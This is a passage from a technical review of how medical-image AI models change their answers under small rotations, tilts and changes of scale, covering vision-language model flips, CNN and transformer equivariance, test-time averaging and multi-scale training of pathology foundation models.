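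Small tilts changed many of the answers that two general models gave about medical images. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, gave the models multiple-choice questions about images including X-rays, CT scans and photographs of the retina. They tilted each image by between 1.5 and 4 degrees, filled the edges by reflection and cropped it to avoid black corners. The answer changed for 57.3 per cent of 192 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B and 63.0 per cent of 200 questions with Gemma-3-12B. Changes to brightness and contrast had a similar effect (58.3 and 51.0 per cent).

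These rates are high partly because Jung and colleagues counted an answer as changed if any of up to 15 random tilts altered it. Random variation in the models' wording did not contribute, because the models always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers reran one complete setting, all 1,040 answers were identical to those from the first run.

The flips arise while the model writes its answer, one word or word fragment at a time, with each choice affecting the next. Jung and colleagues compared the text for original and altered images. At 93 per cent of the points where the two texts diverged, the probabilities of the two most likely continuations were less than 0.3 apart, against 12 per cent elsewhere. When the probabilities are that close, a slight change in the image can change which continuation the model picks, and the reasoning then leads to a different conclusion. A tissue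 patch close to a class boundary flips in a similar way, but a long answer contains many such boundaries.

The more accurate models changed fewer answers. On physics questions whose images had slightly altered exposure, with 15 tries per question, GPT-5.5 changed 9.6 per cent of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 changed 21.7 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Jung and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 on tilted medical images.

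*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, three of them medical, on 40 image alterations, including rotation and scaling. When answering questions about the altered images, Gemini-2.5-flash lost 36.1 points of accuracy and MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1. These figures pool many alterations. Blurring reduced question-answering accuracy most, by around 8 points, so rotation must have reduced it less.

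There is much less evidence on upside-down scans. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) studied BiomedCLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. When they turned one liver image upside down, its score fell from 0.459 to 0.306. They suggest that BiomedCLIP had learned only from scans in standard positions. That may well be right, but a result from one image cannot show how often such a fall occurs or whether it would change a diagnosis.

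A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the answer should change. Rotating a CT slice by 180 degrees moves an organ on the left of the picture to the right, which changes the correct answer to a question about its place in the picture. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and Janus Pro such questions about 4,878 abdominal slices that they had randomly rotated and mirrored, for example whether the left kidney lay below the stomach. Each model was right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

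Wolf and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's left-right answers with standard anatomy. The answers matched the textbook position 75.7 per cent of the time and the picture 50.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers marked the organs with letters and asked about the letters without naming the organs, accuracy rose above 85 per cent, so the model could read positions from a slice. Once a question named the liver and the stomach, it mostly relied on where those organs usually lie. For a patient with mirrored organs, it would tend to report the normal arrangement.

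Counting flips would miss this failure and might make the model look better. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found the same problem in *PSF-Med*, where they reworded questions about chest X-rays and left the images unchanged. Rewording changed between 3 and 37 per cent of the answers across nine models, but some of the models with the lowest rates gave largely the same answers without the X-ray.

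## Why does a network trained on rotated images still change its answer?

Lafarge and colleagues trained a network to detect dividing cells using randomly rotated patches, and Young and colleagues trained melanoma models on rotated photographs. In both studies, the models still changed their predictions when the researchers rotated the test images. Some of the causes lie in how a network's layers compute, and others in the limits of what a network can learn from rotated training images. Rotating a digital image also alters its pixels, which can cause some of the instability measured in a test.

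### Filters that fit one orientation

A convolution filter is a small grid of weights. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Suppose a three-by-three filter has columns of −1, 0 and 1, and lies over an area that is dark (0) except for a bright right-hand column (1). Each row adds 1, so the response is 3. If the image is rotated 90° clockwise, the bright pixels form the bottom row instead. The −1 and 1 in that row cancel, so the response drops to 0.

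The general rule, for an image x, a filter ψ and a quarter turn g, is

(gx) ∗ ψ = g(x ∗ g⁻¹ψ),

where ∗ means sliding the filter over the image and g⁻¹ is the opposite turn. Sliding a filter over the turned image gives the same map, apart from its position, as sliding a filter turned the other way over the original. A CNN therefore responds to a turned image as it would to the upright one if someone had turned all its filters.

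The network can compensate only by learning rotated copies of each filter. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) gives the example of a CNN that needs one filter for horizontal lines and another for vertical ones. Veeling and colleagues cite earlier evidence that CNNs use a large part of their weights for such copies. A layer with 64 filters that needs each pattern in four rotations and their mirror images can learn only eight patterns.

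Training adjusts each rotated copy of a filter separately, so the copies don't have to match. The next layer must also combine them consistently, with its own weights rearranged for each orientation. Small mismatches at every layer can add up and change the score.

### Grids that shift when the image turns

Most CNNs shrink their feature maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each small window (max pooling). The windows start from the top left corner, wherever the tissue lies. For example, if a row holds the values 9, 1, 1, 1, 5 and the windows are two values wide, they cover the first four values and give 9 and 1, leaving out the 5. If the row is reversed, the windows give 5 and 1, leaving out the 9.

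Edixhoven and colleagues proved when this problem disappears for quarter turns. If the map is i pixels wide, the window k pixels wide, and the window moves s pixels at a time, every shrinking layer must satisfy

(i − k) mod s = 0,

so that the last window ends exactly at the edge. With a window of 3 and a step of 2, a map 33 pixels wide meets the condition and one 32 pixels wide does not. The team tested this on a small network with turned filter copies built in, which should have been unable to distinguish an image from its quarter turn. At 32 pixels they could train it to tell the two apart perfectly, and at 33 they could not.

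They then trained larger networks of this kind for ordinary classification, which does not reward detecting orientation. On everyday photographs, the mismatch between the final maps of upright and rotated images first fell, then rose above its pre-training level. On the lymph node patches of Veeling and colleagues, the mismatch grew throughout training, although tissue has no preferred direction. Networks with this flaw performed significantly worse on orientations missing from their training images than networks whose widths met the condition.

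Pooling grids also make a network unstable when an image only shifts. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) traced a periodic fluctuation in VGG-16, an older CNN, to its pooling windows. A one-pixel shift puts new pixels in every window, while a shift by a whole window width lines them up again. The researchers attribute most of the network's shift sensitivity to its last layers, which give each position in the final map its own weights. Averaging each map over all positions before those layers cut the average loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. Position-specific weights should also make a network sensitive to rotation, because rotation moves every off-centre feature to a new position.

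### Tiles and position codes in transformers

A vision transformer has no sliding filters, but orientation enters its calculations at the start. It converts each tile into a vector

z = Et + p,

where t lists the tile's pixel values, E is a table of learned weights and p is a position code, a vector that marks the tile's place in the grid. For a tile 14 pixels wide with three colours, t has 588 values.

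A quarter turn changes both parts of the sum. It rearranges the pixels inside the tile, so each weight in E multiplies a different pixel. It also moves the tile, so a clockwise turn takes the top left tile to the top right corner, where it receives that corner's code. The attention steps that follow treat the vectors as an unordered set, so they add no preference for direction. The network still needs the codes, because without them it could not tell an intact gland from the same tiles in random order.

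A 30-degree turn changes more because the tile borders cut the tissue along different lines. A nucleus that filled one tile may be split across two or more.

According to Elphick and colleagues, pathology foundation models are unstable because nothing in the transformer's design favours rotation. They suggest that such models need rotation augmentation to become stable.

### What rotating a digital image does to its pixels

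When software rotates an image by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, it usually estimates the new pixel values by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels, which smooths the image. If neighbouring pixels varied independently, like the grain in a photograph, interpolation at random offsets would reduce the standard deviation of their values by about a third. Larger structures such as whole nuclei would be smoothed much less.

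Copying the nearest pixel avoids the smoothing but makes edges jagged. Edixhoven and colleagues found that this also affected their networks' performance, so they used bilinear interpolation for every rotation.

The black corners left by rotation are the larger problem. Wölflein and colleagues found that they caused most of Lunit-DINO's apparent sensitivity to rotation, and removed them by zooming in. Edixhoven and colleagues instead blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so the visible content was the same at every angle. They did this to the training images too, so that the network would be used to the black border. This removes about a fifth of each patch. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues kept the full frame by tiling copies of the image, transforming the resulting mosaic and cutting out the centre. This leaves no black areas, but on a tissue patch it would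 fill the corners with tissue from elsewhere in the patch.

When a technician lays a section on the glass at 30 degrees, the scanner records it sharply, with real tissue in every corner. Software rotation at angles between quarter turns can blur the image and leave corners without real tissue, so it tends to overstate how much a network would change its answer in a laboratory. These artifacts don't explain changes in the network's answer under quarter turns and mirroring.

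### What training on rotated copies teaches

Rotation augmentation does push a network towards stability, and for one common measure of error the effect can be written out exactly. Let x be a training image with correct answer y, let f be the network, and let m be its mean prediction over all the turned copies gx. Then

mean of (f(gx) − y)² = (m − y)² + mean of (f(gx) − m)².

The left side is the average error over the copies, which training reduces. The last term is the spread of the predictions across orientations, so training reduces instability along with ordinary error. Most classifiers use a different error measure that does not split exactly this way, but it also penalises disagreement between copies.

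In a simple network with several layers but no non-linear steps, ideal training on rotated copies would be enough to produce invariance. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) compared this augmentation with building invariance into the design. Training could come to rest at the same points with both methods, and the only stable one was the best solution.

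Real networks are non-linear and train for a limited time, and the penalty covers only the training images at the angles that happened to come up. Predictions for a new patch can vary widely as it is rotated, because training never penalised that variation. Veeling and colleagues make this objection, and measurements on vision models support it. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on unfamiliar kinds of images. In a hospital, these could be slides from a new scanner or of an unusual tumour.

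Lafarge and colleagues add two further objections to augmentation. The network has to use weights for geometry when those weights could otherwise describe tissue, and augmentation acts only on the image as a whole. Rotating a patch by 90 degrees rotates every gland and nucleus with it, so augmentation never produces an image of one gland rotated while its neighbours stay in place. Real tissue contains such variations, and the network has to learn them from whatever examples are in the slides.

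Augmentation has produced measurable but partial gains. *SEIS* (2026) scored how steady each layer's output stayed under geometric changes in an 18-layer CNN. With augmentation, the deepest layer's score rose from about 0.28 to 0.41. Veeling and colleagues added quarter turns and mirror images to the training of a standard CNN with 128,000 weights. Its accuracy on lymph node patches rose from 87.6 to 88.1 per cent, but its AUC fell from 0.955 to 0.951. The network may have had too few weights to learn extra copies of its filters.

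### PathDino and training through the full circle

*Rotation-Agnostic Image Representation Learning for Digital Pathology* (Alfasly, Shafique and colleagues, 2023) describes the most thorough use of rotation augmentation in pathology. The researchers trained PathDino, a vision transformer with only five blocks and about 9 million weights, on some 6 million patches from 11,765 slides. They cut two large pieces and eight small ones from each patch and trained the network to produce matching outputs for all of them.

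For patches 1,024 pixels wide, the software also rotated every piece by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees, cropping it before and after the rotation. Even after a 45-degree rotation, a patch this large contains an upright square about 724 pixels wide with no empty corners, which is large enough for a network that takes 512-pixel-wide images. For patches 512 pixels wide, the software rotated large pieces only by multiples of 90 degrees, but still rotated small pieces by any angle.

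Alfasly and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on PathDino's embeddings and compared them with those of larger models. One of these, iBOT-Path, had about 86 million weights and was trained on 40 million patches. PathDino's F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 79.6 against 73.8 for iBOT-Path on lymph node patches, and 88.6 against 85.1 on breast tumour subtypes. It was slightly lower on skin cancer (71.4 against 73.1) and much lower on a task with 19 organs (84.8 against 95.8).

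These scores measure accuracy on unrotated patches. Alfasly and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical PathDino without rotated images, or check whether its predictions changed when a patch was rotated. PathDino's 512-pixel version also takes in more tissue at once than most of its rivals, which may explain some of its lead.

In a stability test by Elphick and colleagues, PathDino had the highest neighbour overlap, ahead of a model with 1.1 billion weights. A small model can therefore be more stable than a much larger one, but the comparison cannot show how much of PathDino's lead is due to training on rotated images and how much to its size or training data.

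### When is learned stability enough?

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, larger datasets, larger models and modern training methods all reduced equivariance errors more than a design change that smooths feature maps before shrinking them.

Chen and colleagues tested this on tissue by fully retraining their six general-purpose networks on randomly turned and mirrored patches, then measuring how much accuracy test-time averaging still added. A smaller gain means that fewer orientation errors remain. The average gain fell from 1.28 to 0.80 percentage points. It shrank by a factor of 2.5 on the 31-class task, which had 190,000 training patches, but did not shrink on the polyp task, which had 2,175. For a hospital with a few thousand labelled patches, augmentation during retraining may do little to stabilize a network.

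It is an open question whether very large amounts of data make built-in symmetry unnecessary, and the most detailed work on it comes from outside medicine. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one that had equivariance to rotation, reflection and shifts built in. Both were trained to predict how simulated solid objects move and collide. When data were scarce, the standard transformer matched the equivariant one if it was trained with augmentation and went through the same examples thousands of times. With plentiful data, the equivariant transformer had about half the error at every amount of computation.

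Error in this experiment fell slowly with computation, so halving it would have taken the standard transformer about 13 times as many operations. This figure overstates the practical advantage of the equivariant model because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. Training times for the same number of operations differed by up to a factor of ten, partly because their equivariant software was less efficient.

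Studies of molecules give mixed results on when built-in equivariance helps most. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), the error of equivariant networks fell faster with scale than that of unconstrained ones, so the gap widened, whereas Brehmer and colleagues had found a roughly constant gap. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) also reports faster improvement with built-in equivariance, but the augmented network was sometimes more accurate when data were scarcest, contrary to the usual expectation that built-in symmetry helps most with little data.

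These results may carry over poorly to tissue. A physics network must predict exact positions and forces, so any error in direction counts against it, whereas a tissue classifier only has to keep each patch on the correct side of a boundary. The foundation models tested by Chen and colleagues do this for about 97 per cent of patches, even though their embeddings are not especially stable. Learned stability at that level is probably enough for a slide result that draws on thousands of patches, but it is less reassuring when the diagnosis depends on a handful.

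### Averaging over turned copies

Test-time averaging works on any finished network. For a set G of image movements, it replaces the network's output f(x) with

F(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum of f(gx) over all g in G,

where |G| is the number of movements in the set. If G contains the four quarter-turn positions of a square patch and their mirror images, F is exactly invariant. For any movement h in G,

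F(hx) = (1/|G|) × the sum of f(ghx) = (1/|G|) × the sum of f(gx) = F(x),

because as g runs through the set, the combined movement gh also runs through every member of the set exactly once. A patch that scored 0.55 upright and 0.45 after a quarter turn now has one score in all eight positions, so it cannot flip between them.

The proof requires a complete set of turns and reflections. Chen and colleagues also tried using only four versions of each image: the original, its two mirror images and the half turn. This captured most of the accuracy gain, but the answer can still change after a quarter turn. The proof also requires movements that lose no image information. It fails for a set of 16 angles spaced 22.5 degrees apart, because two turns of 22.5 degrees blur the pixels more than one turn of 45 degrees.

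The proof shows that averaging guarantees equivariance for the final answer on a patch under these eight movements, although Veeling and colleagues write that it "does not provide guarantees on equivariance". The guarantee also holds for tumour maps if the software returns each map to its original position before averaging.

Their objection does hold for the layers inside the network, which depend on orientation as much as before. An image made from an internal layer, for example to show which cells influenced a result, can still change when the patch is rotated. The network also still uses some of its weights for rotated copies of its filters.

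The guarantee also does not cover angles between multiples of 90 degrees, which matter most in practice. Technicians lay sections at arbitrary angles, so two placements will seldom differ by exactly 90 degrees. If they differ by 30, the two resulting sets of eight images have none in common. Averaging should still help, since a mean of eight scores usually varies less than a single score, but only a test can establish by how much.

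A network can also give the same wrong answer in all eight orientations. Chen and colleagues could not reliably predict from the original view whether a changed answer would correct a mistake or introduce one (AUC about 0.56). Averaging predictions across orientations still gave a small but reliable gain, raising balanced accuracy in 50 of their 60 combinations of model and patch collection, but it did not raise the AUC of Young and colleagues' skin models.

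Averaging also made predictions less confident. On the 31-class task, this narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.058 to 0.049 for the foundation models, which had been overconfident. For the general-purpose networks, which had been well calibrated, the gap widened from 0.011 to 0.036. A decision threshold chosen for single views may therefore be wrong for averaged scores.

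Averaging takes eight runs of the network per patch, so a slide with 10,000 patches needs 80,000 runs, often of a model with hundreds of millions of weights. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gain in accuracy rarely justifies this for pathology foundation models, and recommend averaging only the uncertain patches. They measure uncertainty by entropy, scaled from 0 (all probability on one class) to 1 (all classes equally likely). On the 31-class task, only 21 per cent of patches needed averaging with a cut-off of 0.25, which kept about 85 per cent of the accuracy gain with roughly 2.5 runs per patch. A cut-off of 0.05 kept all of the gain with about 4.2 runs per patch.

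Averaging only the patches whose single-view entropy exceeds a cut-off saves computation, but it no longer guarantees the same answer when a patch is rotated. The entropy can change with rotation, so a patch may fall below the cut-off in one position and keep its single-view answer, then rise above it after a quarter turn and get the averaged answer, which may be a different class.

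## Should a change of scale leave the answer unchanged?

The diagnosis should stay the same when only the scan resolution changes, as long as the coarser image still shows the detail the diagnosis depends on. A laboratory can scan the same tissue at 0.25 or 0.5 microns per pixel, and the nuclei are the same size either way. But software can also enlarge an image while the network still treats each pixel as the same width of tissue. Every nucleus then looks bigger than it is, and pathologists treat enlarged nuclei as a sign of cancer. A network that changes its answer in this case may be interpreting the image reasonably, with the wrong scale as its only error.

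People call both operations scaling, and a stability test that confuses them can count correct behaviour as a fault.

### Pixels and microns

An object d microns wide covers

n = d / m

pixels in an image with m microns per pixel. A nucleus 8 microns wide therefore spans 16 pixels at 0.5 mpp and 32 at 0.25 mpp. The same sum gives the tissue that a patch covers:

| Scale | Usual label | Width of an 8-micron nucleus | Tissue across a 224-pixel patch |
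|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mpp | 40× | 32 pixels | 56 microns |
| 0.5 mpp | 20× | 16 pixels | 112 microns |
| 1.0 mpp | 10× | 8 pixels | 224 microns |
| 2.0 mpp | 5× | 4 pixels | 448 microns |

If the patch width in pixels stays fixed, raising the mpp shows more of the surrounding tissue in less detail, like moving a camera away from a mole. At 2.0 mpp, a nucleus is four pixels across and its internal texture is no longer visible.

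To state the reasonable demand, let I(T, m) be the image of a piece of tissue T at m microns per pixel, and let the network f receive both the image and its mpp. Then, if the detail survives,

f(I(T, 0.25), 0.25) = f(I(T, 0.5), 0.5).

Most networks receive only the pixels, without the slide's mpp. A nucleus 32 pixels wide could be an ordinary 8-micron nucleus at 0.25 mpp or a 16-micron one at 0.5 mpp, and the image of the nucleus alone is not enough to distinguish them. Software usually avoids this ambiguity by resampling every slide to the mpp used in training, which works only if the recorded mpp is correct.

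Magnification labels on scans are approximate. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, used 20× images with 0.54 microns per pixel, so an 8-micron nucleus spans about 15 pixels instead of the 16 it would span at 0.5 microns per pixel. Such small errors may matter little, since zooming was among the mildest alterations in the tests by Yajnik and colleagues. A missing label is more serious, and Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021), in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, point out that many images in open collections such as PubMed Central come without a magnification. If software treats an image with 0.25 microns per pixel as one with 0.5, every nucleus appears twice as wide as it is.

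### Gaps between the training scales

Developers often train foundation models on patches at the four scales in the table, but a pathologist can view a digital slide at any scale in between. *Mind the Gap* (2026), by researchers in Berlin, examines how well the models perform at these intermediate scales.

They began with a simple model of training. Practice at scale x should help at scale y, they assumed, to the extent that two patches centred on the same spot show the same tissue. A 224-pixel patch covers a square 224x microns wide, so the smaller patch fills this fraction of the larger one:

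K(x, y) = (min(x, y) / max(x, y))².

For 1.0 and 2.0 mpp the overlap is (1/2)², or 0.25. The training signal that reaches scale y is then

S(y) = ∫ p(x) K(x, y) dx, taken from 0.25 to 2.0 mpp,

where p(x) describes how often training uses scale x. If training uses only the four standard scales, equally often, S(y) is just the mean of four overlaps:

S(1.0) = (0.0625 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25) / 4 ≈ 0.39

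S(1.5) = (0.028 + 0.111 + 0.444 + 0.563) / 4 ≈ 0.29.

The signal at 1.5 mpp is about a quarter weaker than at 1.0 mpp. Because K depends only on the ratio of the two scales, an equally deep gap appears near 0.33 mpp, between 0.25 and 0.5 mpp.

The researchers' remedy was to draw a new scale at random for every training patch. To make a patch at a target scale t from tissue stored at scale s, the software crops a square of

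crop width = patch width × t / s

and resizes it. For a 224-pixel patch at 1.5 mpp, it crops 336 pixels from an image at 1.0 mpp and shrinks them to 224. This needs no new scans and no change to the network.

Drawing scales evenly from the whole range raises S(1.5) to about 0.50, but S(0.25) drops from 0.33 to about 0.13. Only a seventh of the range lies between 0.25 and 0.5 mpp, and a scale at the end of the range receives help from one side only. The researchers therefore worked out two other ways of sampling. One aims for the highest average signal, with a term that keeps the samples spread out, and its solution is

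p(x) proportional to exp(K̄(x) / λ),

where K̄(x) is the total help that a patch at scale x gives to the whole range and λ controls the spread. At λ = 1, the value they used for their main results, this formula picks scales around 1.3 mpp about twice as often as 0.25 mpp. The other method makes the weakest signal as strong as possible, and it oversamples both ends of the range.

### What continuous sampling changed

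The team trained small vision transformers with each method on patches from 200,000 slides, repeating every training run three times. They first measured the effective rank of the embeddings of 10,000 patches, which is roughly the number of independent directions the embeddings use. Models trained at a single scale lost up to 40 per cent of their effective rank at scales far from the one used in training. Models trained at the four standard scales had a lower effective rank between those scales, most of all at 1.5 mpp, and continuous sampling removed these dips.

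To see whether this affected predictions, they built two collections of patches at seven scales. TCGA-MS has 16 tumour subtypes from 128 slides, and BRACS-MS has six kinds of breast lesion, from benign to invasive, from 269 slides. They trained simple classifiers on embeddings from the four standard scales and tested them at all seven. Balanced accuracy on TCGA-MS with a linear classifier was:

| Test scale | Four fixed scales | Continuous, even sampling | Continuous, highest average signal |
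|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mpp | 19.9% | 20.3% | 20.1% |
| 0.375 mpp | 19.2% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| 0.5 mpp | 23.1% | 24.1% | 24.3% |
| 0.75 mpp | 22.4% | 25.9% | 26.1% |
| 1.0 mpp | 25.8% | 26.8% | 26.9% |
| 1.5 mpp | 22.9% | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| 2.0 mpp | 24.7% | 26.2% | 27.3% |

Guessing would score about 6 per cent, so these small models were far from useful, but the pattern is clear. The largest gain, 4.4 points, came at 1.5 mpp, where the signal from the four fixed scales is weakest. Continuous sampling did not reduce accuracy at the standard scales, even at 0.25 mpp, where S(y) falls by more than half and the theory predicts a worse result. S(y) seems to predict the dips well but the ends of the range poorly.

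The gains also depended on the task and the classifier. On BRACS-MS at 1.5 mpp, even sampling gained 3.9 points with a nearest-neighbour classifier but only 0.2 with a linear one. The method designed to protect the weakest scale gave no better accuracy at the ends of the range. The researchers suggest that telling tumour subtypes apart may not require the finest cell detail, and that counting dividing cells could be a better test.

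They then tested published models and found that Virchow, Prov-GigaPath and UNI, which were trained mainly at 0.5 mpp, lost accuracy as the test scale moved away from 0.5. At 2.0 mpp on TCGA-MS, these models trailed Virchow2, which was trained at all four standard scales, by up to 12 points. The classifiers on top were trained on patches at 2.0 mpp, so their unfamiliarity with that scale cannot explain the gap. Other differences between the models, such as training data, may account for part of it.

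Virchow2's accuracy also dipped between training scales. The team drew a straight line between its accuracies at neighbouring training scales and measured how far its accuracy at the midpoint fell below that line. The largest shortfalls were 1.5 points at 1.5 mpp on TCGA-MS, and 1.4 and 1.1 points at 0.375 and 0.75 mpp on BRACS-MS. The same calculation for the small model in the table gives a dip of about 2.3 points at 1.5 mpp. The researchers attributed Virchow2's smaller dips to its size and more varied training data.

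All these figures are accuracies at each scale, so they don't show how many individual cases received a different answer when the scale changed. Accuracy also varies with scale because the task does. On BRACS-MS, the linear classifier for the model trained at four scales scored 33 per cent at 0.25 mpp and 46 per cent at 2.0 mpp, where a patch shows 64 times as much tissue. The BRACS-MS patches are concentric crops from the same lesions, so researchers could use them to count changed answers. Some of those changes may be justified, however, because a view 448 microns wide contains evidence that a view 56 microns wide leaves out.

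### Newer models and the choice of scale

Some developers already sample scales continuously. In *DaX*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on 104,569 slides at scales from 2.5× to 20×, or about 4 to 0.5 mpp. They stored patches 1,920 pixels wide at four anchor scales and produced the scales in between by random cropping and resizing. The stored patches span from just under 1 to 7.7 millimetres of tissue. The network had to match views of small regions with views of the larger regions around them, so that it would learn to connect nuclei with tissue architecture. The training images also included rotations by arbitrary angles.

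In a second stage, Zhao and colleagues trained the same network on several input sizes, because laboratories cut patches of different widths. DaX did well on their benchmark of 161 slide-level tasks from 44 public datasets, which compares how well models predict diagnoses, mutations and outcomes. The benchmark doesn't test whether a slide gets the same answer at two scales. The training range also leaves out 0.25 mpp, where nuclei show the most detail.

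The evaluation of Digepath, a model for the digestive tract, comes closer to testing the harmless kind of scaling, because the tissue stayed the same and only the sampling changed. In *Subspecialty-Specific Foundation Model for Intelligent Gastrointestinal Pathology*, Zhu, Ling and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 353 million images at 2.5×, 5×, 10× and 20×, then had it sort regions of stomach tissue into 11 classes at input widths from 224 to 1,120 pixels. Digepath's accuracy varied by 0.91 percentage points over this range, against 2.02 for Prov-GigaPath. It peaked at 95.46 per cent at 672 pixels, and combining the predictions from several sizes raised it to 96.31 per cent.

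So the diagnosis can largely survive coarser sampling, at least on this task. But Zhu and colleagues note that shrinking the regions to 224 pixels obscured the enlarged nuclei and coarse chromatin (the stained material inside the nucleus) that mark high-grade precancerous tissue, though they report that Digepath could still detect them. The variation of 0.91 points is also a net figure, in which newly correct and newly wrong answers cancel out.

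The choice of scale can change which model looks best. Vilars and colleagues compared eight pathology foundation models and three models trained on ordinary photographs. They used maps of gene activity in 27 tissue sections, which showed the positions of 52 cell types. They split each model's embeddings into simpler features and scored how closely a group of features followed each cell type without also following others.

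At 20×, with patches covering 120 microns, Virchow came first with 0.371 and UNI2 third with 0.361. On 40× patches, which cover 60 microns, UNI2 came first with 0.297 and Virchow fell to fifth with 0.256. Every model scored lower at 40×, but Virchow, Prov-GigaPath and CHIEF dropped about twice as much as UNI2 and Virchow2. Virchow2 was trained at both scales, which may have helped it. Across the four combinations of training and scoring scale, six to eight of the 55 pairs of models were ordered differently at 40× than at 20×. The pathology models scored higher than the photograph-trained ones throughout.

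Part of the reordering comes from what each patch contains. When Vilars and colleagues ran the whole procedure at 40×, the scores for fat cells, smooth muscle and the hormone-producing islets of the pancreas dropped most, probably because a 60-micron view shows too little of their surroundings. The score for CD56+ natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, rose, although from close to zero. The researchers suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to dominate an embedding at 20×.

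*Mind the Gap* reports a similar result, with UNI2 strongest at 0.25 to 0.5 mpp and another model, Atlas, better at 1.0 to 2.0 mpp. A developer who chooses a model by its ranking at 0.5 mpp may therefore choose the wrong one for use at 2.0 mpp.

### Building scale into the network

Continuous sampling teaches a network about scale through examples, while a scale-equivariant CNN builds scale into its architecture. The network applies each filter at several sizes and keeps the responses separate, so enlarging the image moves a response from a small copy of the filter to a larger one. Worrall and Welling (2019), in *Deep Scale-spaces*, tested this design on the lymph node patches of Veeling and colleagues, where it outperformed an ordinary network.

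Yang, Dasmahapatra and Mahmoodi (2023), in *Scale-Equivariant UNet for Histopathology Image Segmentation*, built such a network to outline nuclei and tissue types. Each filter mixes a Gaussian blur G of width σ with its two slopes, which respond to vertical and horizontal edges:

F = a·G + b·∂G/∂x + c·∂G/∂y.

Every filter has five copies that share the weights a, b and c but differ in width σ. When an image becomes 1.69 times larger, the copy with σ = 2.5 responds to it much as the copy with σ = 1.5 responded to the original, because 2.5 / 1.5 is about 1.67. Each copy makes its own prediction, and the network gives more weight to confident predictions. Training adjusts each σ within its own range. When the researchers removed these limits, several copies drifted to the same width and accuracy fell.

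An ordinary CNN and an equivariant network were trained on images at the original scale only, then tested on copies resized by factors from 0.25 to 4. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the tissue types, with 100 as a perfect match. On breast cancer slides, the CNN averaged 34.5 over all test scales and the equivariant network averaged 42.4. The two scored about the same near the training scale.

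The gain is only partial. The best of the five copies scored about 58 at the original scale, 30 on images shrunk to a quarter and 25 on images enlarged four times. The internal maps' departure from exact equivariance fell from 0.74 to 0.54, where 0 would be exact. Yang and colleagues trained none of their networks on rescaled images, the usual alternative to building scale into the network, so their experiment does not compare the two approaches. *Mind the Gap* suggests that training on many scales works well across an eightfold range. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026) says it is unclear how well rescaled training images would work over wider ranges.

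If the true mpp is known, a simpler fix is to shrink an image that is four times too large back to the training scale before the network processes it, which loses very little. Built-in scale handling is most useful where the mpp is missing or wrong.

No network design can handle scaling as neatly as quarter turns. Four quarter turns bring an image back to where it started, but repeated enlargement never does, so any finite set of scales has a smallest and a largest. Suppose a network averages its answers over copies of an image at half, full and double size. If the image doubles in size, the copies are at full, double and quadruple size. Because the set has changed, the proof that averaging gives an identical answer after a quarter turn does not apply. Shrinking also permanently removes detail. For this reason, *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (2021) rules out full invariance on a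 standard set of small photographs, although its networks handled unfamiliar sizes much better than an ordinary CNN.

### Why a network should not ignore size

Exact scale invariance would be the wrong goal for pathology even if it were possible. A scale-invariant network must give the same answer for a sheet of 8-micron nuclei and an otherwise identical sheet of 16-micron nuclei. In some patches it could still detect enlarged nuclei by comparing them with other cells, because a tumour nucleus twice as wide as the white blood cell beside it stays that way at any magnification. It could not do this in a patch filled entirely with tumour, which has no other cells for comparison.

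Training on photographs makes CNNs insensitive to object size, because an object's distance from the camera doesn't change what it is. A microscope has a fixed viewpoint, so size carries information in its images. Graziani and colleagues looked for the point at which two CNNs trained on photographs lose information about size. Using photographs of albatrosses, kites and racing cars, they tried to predict how much of the picture the object filled from each layer's output. For albatrosses in a network called InceptionV3, the quality of this prediction (R², where 1 is perfect) reached 0.84 in a late layer, fell to 0.54 two blocks later and dropped below zero in the final layers. Information about size therefore persists through much of the network and is lost near the end.

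The researchers removed the layers after the peak and trained the rest to predict the average area of nuclei in breast cancer patches at seven magnifications, from 5× to 40×. The average error fell from 81.9 to 54.9 pixels for InceptionV3 and from 70.1 to 54.8 for ResNet50. Training either full network from scratch gave errors above 80. Features learned from photographs were therefore useful for tissue once the layers insensitive to size were removed.

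This shows that the cut-down networks measure nuclei better, which may or may not improve diagnosis. Graziani and colleagues also used the predicted area to estimate the magnification of unlabelled images, and the cut-down networks did this better too. The estimate relies on nuclei having a typical size. Enlarged tumour nuclei at 20× could be mistaken for normal nuclei at 40×, so the method is most likely to fail on the patients for whom nuclear size matters most.

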